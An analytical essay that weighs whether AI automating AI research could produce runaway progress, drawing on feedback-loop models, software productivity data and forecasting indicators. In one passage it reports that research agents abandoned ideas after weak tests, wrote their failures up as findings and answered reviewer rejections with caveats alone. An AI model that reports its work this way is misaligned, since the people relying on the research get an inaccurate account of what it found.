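METR's time horizon, which mostly reflects software tasks with clear scoring, more than tripled from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Progress on judgement looks slower, though the two are measured on scales too different to compare directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

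In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. High benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee good work. A lack of training data could explain the failures, but so could unfamiliar tools or missing context.

OpenAI's o1 provides better evidence on the cause. OpenAI made it by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, so the difference between the two models mainly reflects the new training. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest gains were in fields with verifiable answers.

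Some skills do carry over to new tasks. For example, OpenAI's o3 learned to work out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations".

### Narrow and broad capability

If training works best on checkable tasks, AI could become very good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps find better algorithms, and a broad kind, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into the search for algorithms, so this feedback loop can accelerate regardless of progress in broad capability.

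Suppose that narrow capability rises in step with algorithmic efficiency A, and that the loop is strong enough to give dA/dt = kA^1.5. Broad capability B also needs data, which stay fixed:

1/B = 1/A + 1/10

When A goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, B goes from 5 to 9.1 to 9.9. A's percentage growth rate keeps rising, but B's peaks when A reaches 10 and then falls. Somebody who saw only the algorithms would see explosive growth, while people in the rest of the economy would see progress levelling off.

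Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They admit that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and the gains would then spread quickly. Conversely, if finding better algorithms takes research judgement that is hard to check, a shortage of data would slow the narrow loop too.

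### Does better research replace data?

The opposing view is that data will not become a bottleneck, because research will make up for any shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from the same data. If so, AI that speeds up algorithmic research also relieves the data shortage.

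Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages and large purchases of material for later training. If so, automated researchers with no new data would achieve less than past rates of progress suggest.

The usual figures for algorithmic efficiency can't settle the disagreement, because they include gains from better data. The experiments by Kim and colleagues show that large savings in data are possible, which supports Ho's view. Laboratories' spending on environments suggests that Millidge is partly right too. Cunningham and colleagues note that, even if he is right, AI could help build the environments, though filtering web text looks like a one-time gain.

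### Ceiling, lower rate or cost

When the stock of text and the training method are fixed, the amount of data limits how much pretraining can improve a model. Better methods have kept raising this limit, so it has not so far proved to be a limit on AI progress as a whole. For tasks that a program can check, data are mainly an expense, which laboratories have so far been able to afford. For work that only people or events can judge, the need for data probably lowers the growth rate, because buying more chips does not make feedback arrive faster.

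A laboratory could test whether its training has reached the data limit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that separates training limited by compute, by data and by model size. Data is the limit if no form of extra compute on the same text improves the model any further, but new text does.

Laboratories' budgets would help show whether the need for data is slowing progress or only making it more expensive. If data take a growing share of spending while capability keeps improving at the old pace, they are only raising costs. If spending on data rises and progress still slows, especially on work that people have to judge, the need for data is lowering the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish the figures.

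## Research work that still needs people

If only an expert can judge a result, research has to wait for the expert. In AI research, people also choose the problems, approve code and decide who gets the chips. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, these jobs take up a growing share of the total time.

### Ninety per cent of the work in no time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the overall gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of:

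1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work instantaneous, the whole project becomes ten times faster, which is the limit from the earlier example of code review. A slower AI can achieve about the same speed-up if it helps with more of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 95 of them 20 times faster. Those 95 days shrink to 4.75 and the other five stay the same, so the project takes 9.75 days, which is about ten times faster.

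| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 4 times faster | AI is 20 times faster | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 16.8 | 100 |

A fourfold speed-up of nearly everything beats an infinite speed-up of half the work.

The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If projects that need a lot of code and little judgement start to take little effort, researchers can do more of them and gain more than the formula allows.

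### The slowest necessary task

Economists' weak-link argument is more pessimistic than Amdahl's law. Suppose a team can write the code for 40 experiments a month, run 30 and interpret ten. It finishes only ten, and faster coding doesn't raise that number. Amdahl's law assumes people can move to whatever work remains, so faster coding helps if the programmers can learn to interpret results.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2017. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) summarises the result: even fully automating some tasks brings only a finite gain if those tasks and the remaining ones are complements. Experimental compute imposes a limit of the same form when labour can't easily replace chips.

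The usual reply is that the list of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking. If people's share of the original work halved every year, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the limit on the speed-up would double every year, from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. But if the share stopped falling at 2 per cent, research could never go more than 50 times faster than without AI. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent automation multiplies the limit by ten, as does going from nothing to 90 per cent.

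The need for people is therefore a friction on the growth rate, and it would disappear if AI could do the whole list.

### Twice as many pull requests

The best evidence on what happens when AI speeds up only part of the work comes from software. Developers submit code in pull requests, bundles of changes that somebody normally checks before they join the main code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

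In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and his co-authors compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 per cent. Neither result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but these methods may understate an effect that grows over time.

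The gain was about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant. This may help explain why experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19 per cent slower with AI in METR's randomised trial in early 2025. The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about today's speeds.

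Human reviewers couldn't keep up at the software company. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By the end, people reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left a written comment on only 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 per cent to 84 per cent.

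The company avoided much of the bottleneck by removing people from it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The human share in Amdahl's law is therefore partly a choice. A laboratory could also go faster by checking less, at some risk.

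AI developers may not have cut back on human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents appeared. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on AI use. Reviewers did leave fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds. By the end of the study period, only 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, compared with about 90 per cent at the software company, so either reviewers were under less pressure or much of the AI use left no trace.

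### More code, few more releases

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to see how far the gains from AI tools carry through to finished products. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the tools' combined effect on each stage of the work.

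| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that there is no estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. Excluding the agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

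The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 per cent.

The pattern was similar in four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users take time to find and adopt new ones.

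A laboratory that writes software for its own training runs doesn't have to find customers for it, so it may lose less of the gain at that step. But it has to work out whether a change really improved the model, which can be harder than deciding whether an app is ready.

### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the parts of research that come before and after the code. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a tabular model differs from its earlier data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model and further credits for chips to produce its own paper. The original authors then graded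 the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts for many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

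A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way, although that agent did find a suitable real-world dataset. The agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Still, bias or one badly configured agent is unlikely to explain the result, because the scores were low and the repeat showed similar failures.

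An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 turned out very differently. Agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents could use the score to check whether an idea was working, while those in the other study had to judge that for themselves.

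How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on how often progress requires answering an open question. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which its models do well. If that is right, agents that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still do most of the work of building the next model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

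### What people say about their own speed

Self-reported speed-ups are larger than most of these measurements. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

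Researchers who honestly report how much AI speeds up their work can still overstate its effect on research as a whole. A researcher might spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest reading, discussing and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the same work takes 28 hours, which is only about 1.4 times faster overall. But a researcher who thinks mainly of the coding will report a fourfold speedup.

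Anthropic's poll covered total output on projects that people would have worked on anyway, so respondents who answered carefully should already have allowed for this. But research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output tends to rise less than people's speed on their own tasks, because labour is only one input. Suppose labour makes up a third of research effort, in line with the earlier cost estimate, and can replace compute moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If every researcher's output quadruples, research effort then rises only about 1.6-fold.

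Some of the extra output is also worth less than it seems. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

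### How fast the list is shrinking

People at AI companies still choose which problems matter, judge which results to trust, review what goes into the code and coordinate the work. Some evidence suggests that AI is taking over parts of each of these tasks.

Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the exact rate is less certain than the fact that it rose. If an automated reviewer had checked every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

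Judgement about research is harder to measure. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human researcher 64 per cent of the time. But that comparison used 129 moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake, so almost any other suggestion had a good chance of being better. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is evidence of progress, but the 64 per cent figure does not mean that the model has better judgement than the staff.

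OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. How much this slows research depends on how long the interventions take and how long agents wait for them. A person who spends 15 minutes on each six-hour task can supervise 24 times as much work as they could do alone. But if an agent gets stuck in the evening and nobody looks until morning, the project loses a night, even if the agent's question takes only 15 minutes to answer.

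Coordination may get harder as the other tasks get easier. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with AI, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Somebody has to decide which of them get chips, and adding more agents only increases the number to choose from.

### Lossy self-improvement

In the Interconnects article *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors. But he expects so much of the gain to be lost in the process that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

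One argument is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model without making anything else worse. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found support this argument, as does the fact that Anthropic's 97 per cent result transferred poorly to larger models. But an agent that speeds up a training run still improves the laboratory's next model, even if it could never have planned that model.

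Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running more agents at once. Many researchers can use three or four agents, he says, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks for them every day. An agent could hand out the tasks instead, but copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. In the Jones equation, such duplication means a low λ. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make progress only ten times faster, though adding more would still speed it up. A strict limit, which Lambert illustrates with Amdahl's law, requires some work that agents cannot do at all, so his second reason depends on the first.

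The remaining friction is office politics, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lambert himself doesn't consider this friction substantial.

These arguments are good reasons to doubt a sudden runaway, but they don't imply that progress will be linear. If people must always do a tenth of the original work, progress can speed up at most tenfold, but exponential growth would remain exponential after that speedup.

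Progress can become linear only if its percentage growth rate keeps falling as capability rises. Lambert expects this because of what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake, the idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. He quotes evidence that patents per head peaked between 1850 and 1900, but this is a weak guide to AI software, where estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1. Lambert doesn't say which measure of progress he expects to be linear. Steady exponential growth is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale such as Elo, so his forecast could come true without any slowdown.

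## Whether feedback outweighs the frictions

AI progress could run away, settle at a higher speed or fade, depending on how much of each improvement survives a full trip around the loop. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which multiplies three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

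Research effort here combines staff, AI labour and experimental compute.

| Friction | What it lowers |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, or researchers duplicate each other's work | Return to research |
| Experiments or AI researchers lack chips, or some tasks still need people | Response of research effort to capability |
| Training data or training compute stay fixed | Response of capability to efficiency |
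| Each generation takes months | None of the three, but growth is slower |
| Chip deliveries slow down, or a company pauses | None of the three, because the condition already holds outside inputs fixed |

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how a shortage of training compute could break the feedback loop. Suppose better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so that capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes models ten times as capable, and raising it further does nothing. Real algorithms have improved most at large scale, but that may be because researchers expected ever larger computers and looked for algorithms that suited them. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could look for algorithms suited to the compute it has.

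### Fifteen per cent per point

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds roughly 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With their return to research of 1, the condition becomes:

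1 × x × 6.5 > 1

The condition holds if x, the response of research effort, is above about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

Nobody has measured x directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in a company poll. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

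At 9 per cent, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.56. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort, making efficiency twice what it would otherwise have been. The resulting 4.5 ECI points raise research effort by another 48 per cent, the next round raises it by 25 per cent, and so on. The original doubling grows to a nearly fivefold increase before the feedback stops adding to it. A feedback loop can therefore amplify progress considerably without sustaining an acceleration.

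Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and were judging their own output rather than that of research as a whole. If research effort rose only 1.6-fold, as in the earlier example where labour makes up a third of it, the gain would be 3 per cent per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain per point would still be 9 per cent, but the gain would be 6 per cent per point over the first 12 and 19 per cent over the last four, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The estimate is therefore decent evidence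 that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about how strong it is now.

They also suggest calculating x from spending, as the share of the research budget that pays for running AI models multiplied by a number that measures how well smarter models substitute for more copies. Older studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. At 0.3, a laboratory would need to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. This is a rough check at best, because the studies date from 2023 and there is almost no public data on the budget share.

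### How far the threshold moves

The threshold depends on the return to research, which in turn depends on the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both rates are uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation with other values, keeping the response of capability at 6.5. Only the 15 per cent in the middle is a published estimate, and the other figures come from repeating the calculation.

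| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort doubles yearly | Research effort triples yearly | Research effort grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 26% | 42% | 61% |
| 3-fold | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5% | 7% | 11% |

If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The rough estimate of 9 per cent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, because laboratories would be getting the same progress from more work.

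I don't put much weight on the 7 per cent, because tenfold growth in efficiency doesn't fit well with a response of 6.5. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the two together should add about 25 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in 15 months, or about 13 a year. A response of about 3.3 would match that, and it brings the threshold back up to 15 per cent. The same correction raises the threshold for threefold growth from 15 to 21 per cent. These figures are rough too, because Anthropic's training compute may not have grown fivefold a year, but they suggest that the threshold is less sensitive to algorithmic progress than the table implies.

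Two of the economists behind the calibration, writing in a METR note, call it "very loose" and a first draft.

### Loops through chips and revenue

The analysis so far has treated the number of chips as fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study networks of technologies in which progress in one speeds up research in others and economic growth pays for more of everything. Cunningham and colleagues use that paper's mathematics, which represents the network as a table of elasticities. Each entry gives how much faster one input grows when another rises by one per cent. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the overall strength of the feedback, is above 1.

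Feedback loops that are too weak on their own can pass this test together. Suppose, for illustration, that a one per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and that a one per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1. Together they could, because the largest eigenvalue of the pair is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. The test doesn't show when the acceleration would happen, and a loop that depends on chip factories takes years to complete one cycle.

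In the economic loop for a single AI company, better models earn more revenue, which the company spends on chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. All three improve the next model. With compute making up two thirds of research effort, adding these paths to the core loop's 0.56 brings the total above 1 if one more ECI point raises the company's budget by about 4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies grows about threefold a year. At 13 ECI points a year, that is about 9 per cent per point, more than twice the 4 per cent needed.

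This result is much too generous. It attributes all of the revenue growth to better models, although some comes from customers who are only now adopting AI. It also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it likes without driving up their price. One company might manage that for a time, but all of them together cannot, because chip packaging and memory are already scarce.

The loop is still weak for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which firms expected AI to raise their output by 0.8 per cent over three years. At the same pace of progress, that is about 0.02 per cent per ECI point. So in the near term the economic loop probably depends on AI companies taking a larger share of the world's chips and capital, and that share can't keep growing for long.

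### More copies or abler ones

The Jones equation treats research as a quantity of interchangeable labour. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

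Sustained acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people remain a bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Each has its own return, which must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the number of research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives the return for efficiency, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

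Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and he estimates the spread of task lengths from METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that earlier work attributes to software, because chips are fixed in his model. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability.

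Both returns are above 1 at these values, but their margins of error are wide. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. The speed of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

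The efficiency result depends on counting only people as research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled every year, because chips have also multiplied. Under that assumption, the return falls from 1.07 to 0.84. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments or training. The capability result may be too high as well, because METR's tasks are clearly specified, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly at open-ended judgement.

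The 9 per cent estimate from Cunningham and colleagues describes how strong the loop has been since early 2025. Tadepalli's conditions describe whether growth would eventually accelerate if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have so far. Both can be right, because a loop can be below the threshold today, while people still do most of the work, and pass it later as AI takes over more of that work.

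### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people that one patient infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1.

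Suppose an improvement adds one unit of extra progress in its first cycle. With a reproduction number of 0.8, it adds 0.8 units in the next cycle, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of about five. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the additions grow by a fifth each cycle and never stop. But they take ten cycles to grow sixfold, which is five years if each cycle lasts six months. This is why, as Burtsev points out, research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

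In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, making research more productive from the outset speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory that hires better staff may therefore improve its models very quickly and still be below the threshold.

Burtsev also extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another, and finds that the field as a whole can be self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. If each unit of progress at a laboratory contributes 0.7 units to its own next model and 0.4 to its rivals' models, the feedback appears to be fading in the laboratory's internal records, but the total is 1.1, which is above the 1 needed for self-amplification. Calibrations that use one company's data could miss this wider effect.

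### Fast without running away

Automation can make research much faster all at once even if each later improvement is harder to find. An argument against a runaway therefore doesn't rule out a large speed-up, though people often treat it as if it did. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, which credits this point to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how much faster software progress would become without a runaway, assuming that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate.

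A stricter test holds compute fixed. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year and software accounted for half of AI progress, with chips providing the rest. Full automation then suddenly multiplies the speed of software research, and the supply of chips stops growing. The table shows how many years of progress, at the old combined rate, would happen in the first year after automation. It uses λ = 0.5 in the Jones equation, so doubling research effort makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

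| Immediate speed-up of software research | Return of 0.5 | Return of 0.7 | Return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 3.7 | 10.0 |

The speed-ups cover the 2- to 20-fold range that AI researchers guessed in the interviews on experimental compute mentioned earlier. At a return of 0.7, well below the runaway threshold, a 20-fold speed-up still produces 3.7 years of progress in one year. The pace falls throughout, because each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent longer than the one before. After a year, software research is 3.5 times as fast as before automation. It returns to its old speed after about four years, by which time the models have changed enormously.

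The size of the immediate speed-up matters as much as the return. If the speed-up is only twofold and the return is below 1, the first year brings less progress than an ordinary year, because new chips no longer contribute. Even full automation doesn't guarantee a large speed-up. If models can learn difficult new skills only through training, a laboratory full of fast AI researchers is limited to the current model's skills until the next model is ready.

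Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. By the arithmetic behind the table, fitting three years of progress into one requires an immediate 6-fold speed-up at a return of 1 and a 13-fold speed-up at 0.7. Fitting in ten years requires a 20-fold speed-up at a return of 1 but more than 460-fold at 0.7. Diminishing returns therefore make the most extreme outcomes very unlikely, but a few years of progress in one year is still quite possible.

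### Why one measurement cannot settle it

A runaway speed-up and a fading one look much alike in the early months. With a tenfold speed-up under the same assumptions, returns of 0.7, 1 and 1.2 produce 1.0, 1.25 and 1.4 years of progress in the first three months, and the errors in today's measurements could easily hide those differences. After a year, the totals are 2.6, 5 and 13.5 years. With returns of 1.2, progress goes to infinity a month later unless something stops it.

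Even an exact measurement of the loop's present strength would not show whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord calculates when a quantity becomes infinite by adding up the time it needs for each small gain from its present level upward, so the answer depends on how growth behaves at levels that no AI has reached. For example, when A is 10, a one per cent rise in A raises the speed of growth by 1.43 per cent under both dA/dt = A^1.43 and dA/dt = A log A, but only the first equation has a finite-time singularity. The second would also have one if its logarithm were squared.

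A reading above 1 may also come from a burst of growth in an area near its ceiling, such as chip routines, and a reading below 1 can rise as AI learns the remaining research tasks. A series of readings would be more informative, but it couldn't rule out a friction that has not yet started to slow progress.

This may be why experts' forecasts differ so much, though the forecasts also tend to be about different events. In a 2025 pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. That would be a large speed-up but not necessarily a runaway. Jack Clark gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but his forecast doesn't cover how much faster progress would then be. The podcast host Rob Wiblin,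 who interviewed Ord in July 2026, says Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and stresses the "probably".

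## What to measure and how to read it

Forecasters need several indicators of the loop's strength, each measured the same way each year. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14, from staff surveys to software that logs how researchers spend their time. They warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. For example, compute's share of research spending should rise as AI replaces people, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

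Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for the numbers needed to check whether AI research meets their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and how much AI contributes directly to new discoveries.

The table covers nine indicators that bear on the frictions.

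| Indicator | What it measures | Latest value | Publisher | Sign of a binding friction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year | Progress of the best models across many benchmarks | About 16 a year, August 2025 to September 2026; record score of 174 by November 2026 | Epoch AI | Fewer points a year over several releases | Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Fall in the training compute needed for a given capability | 1.5- to 10-fold a year, estimates from 2024 to 2026 | Several groups, collected by Cunningham and colleagues | Slower growth while research effort keeps rising | Little public data on training compute since 2024 |
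| Research effort by input | Growth in staff, experimental compute and AI labour | Staff and chips about threefold a year, September 2026; AI labour unknown | Cunningham and colleagues | Effort grows faster than efficiency for years | No public figures on how budgets divide |
| Experimental compute per researcher | Chips available for testing each researcher's ideas | No regular figure | Nobody | Falls as agents multiply, and progress slows too | Depends on whether agents count as researchers |
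| Generation time | Time from one model to the successor it helped to build | One to two years, early 2025 | Forethought | Stops falling although other work gets faster | Release dates don't reveal it |
| Share of research that AI leads | Work that AI mostly completes from a high-level prompt | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic | Stalls with the same kinds of work left over | The company rates itself |
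| Pace of one laboratory's models | Yearly benchmark gains compared with an earlier period | 1.9 times the earlier pace, October 2026 | METR | Falls back towards 1 or below | Depends on the baseline and the models included |
| Speed-up of whole projects | Time to finish research with and without AI | No public trial with current models | Nobody | Stays low while coding gets faster | Trials are expensive and people's skills vary |
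| Human intervention rate | Tasks that agents can't finish alone | 65% of four- to eight-hour tasks, October 2026 | OpenAI | Stops falling on long or vague tasks | The mix of tasks changes |

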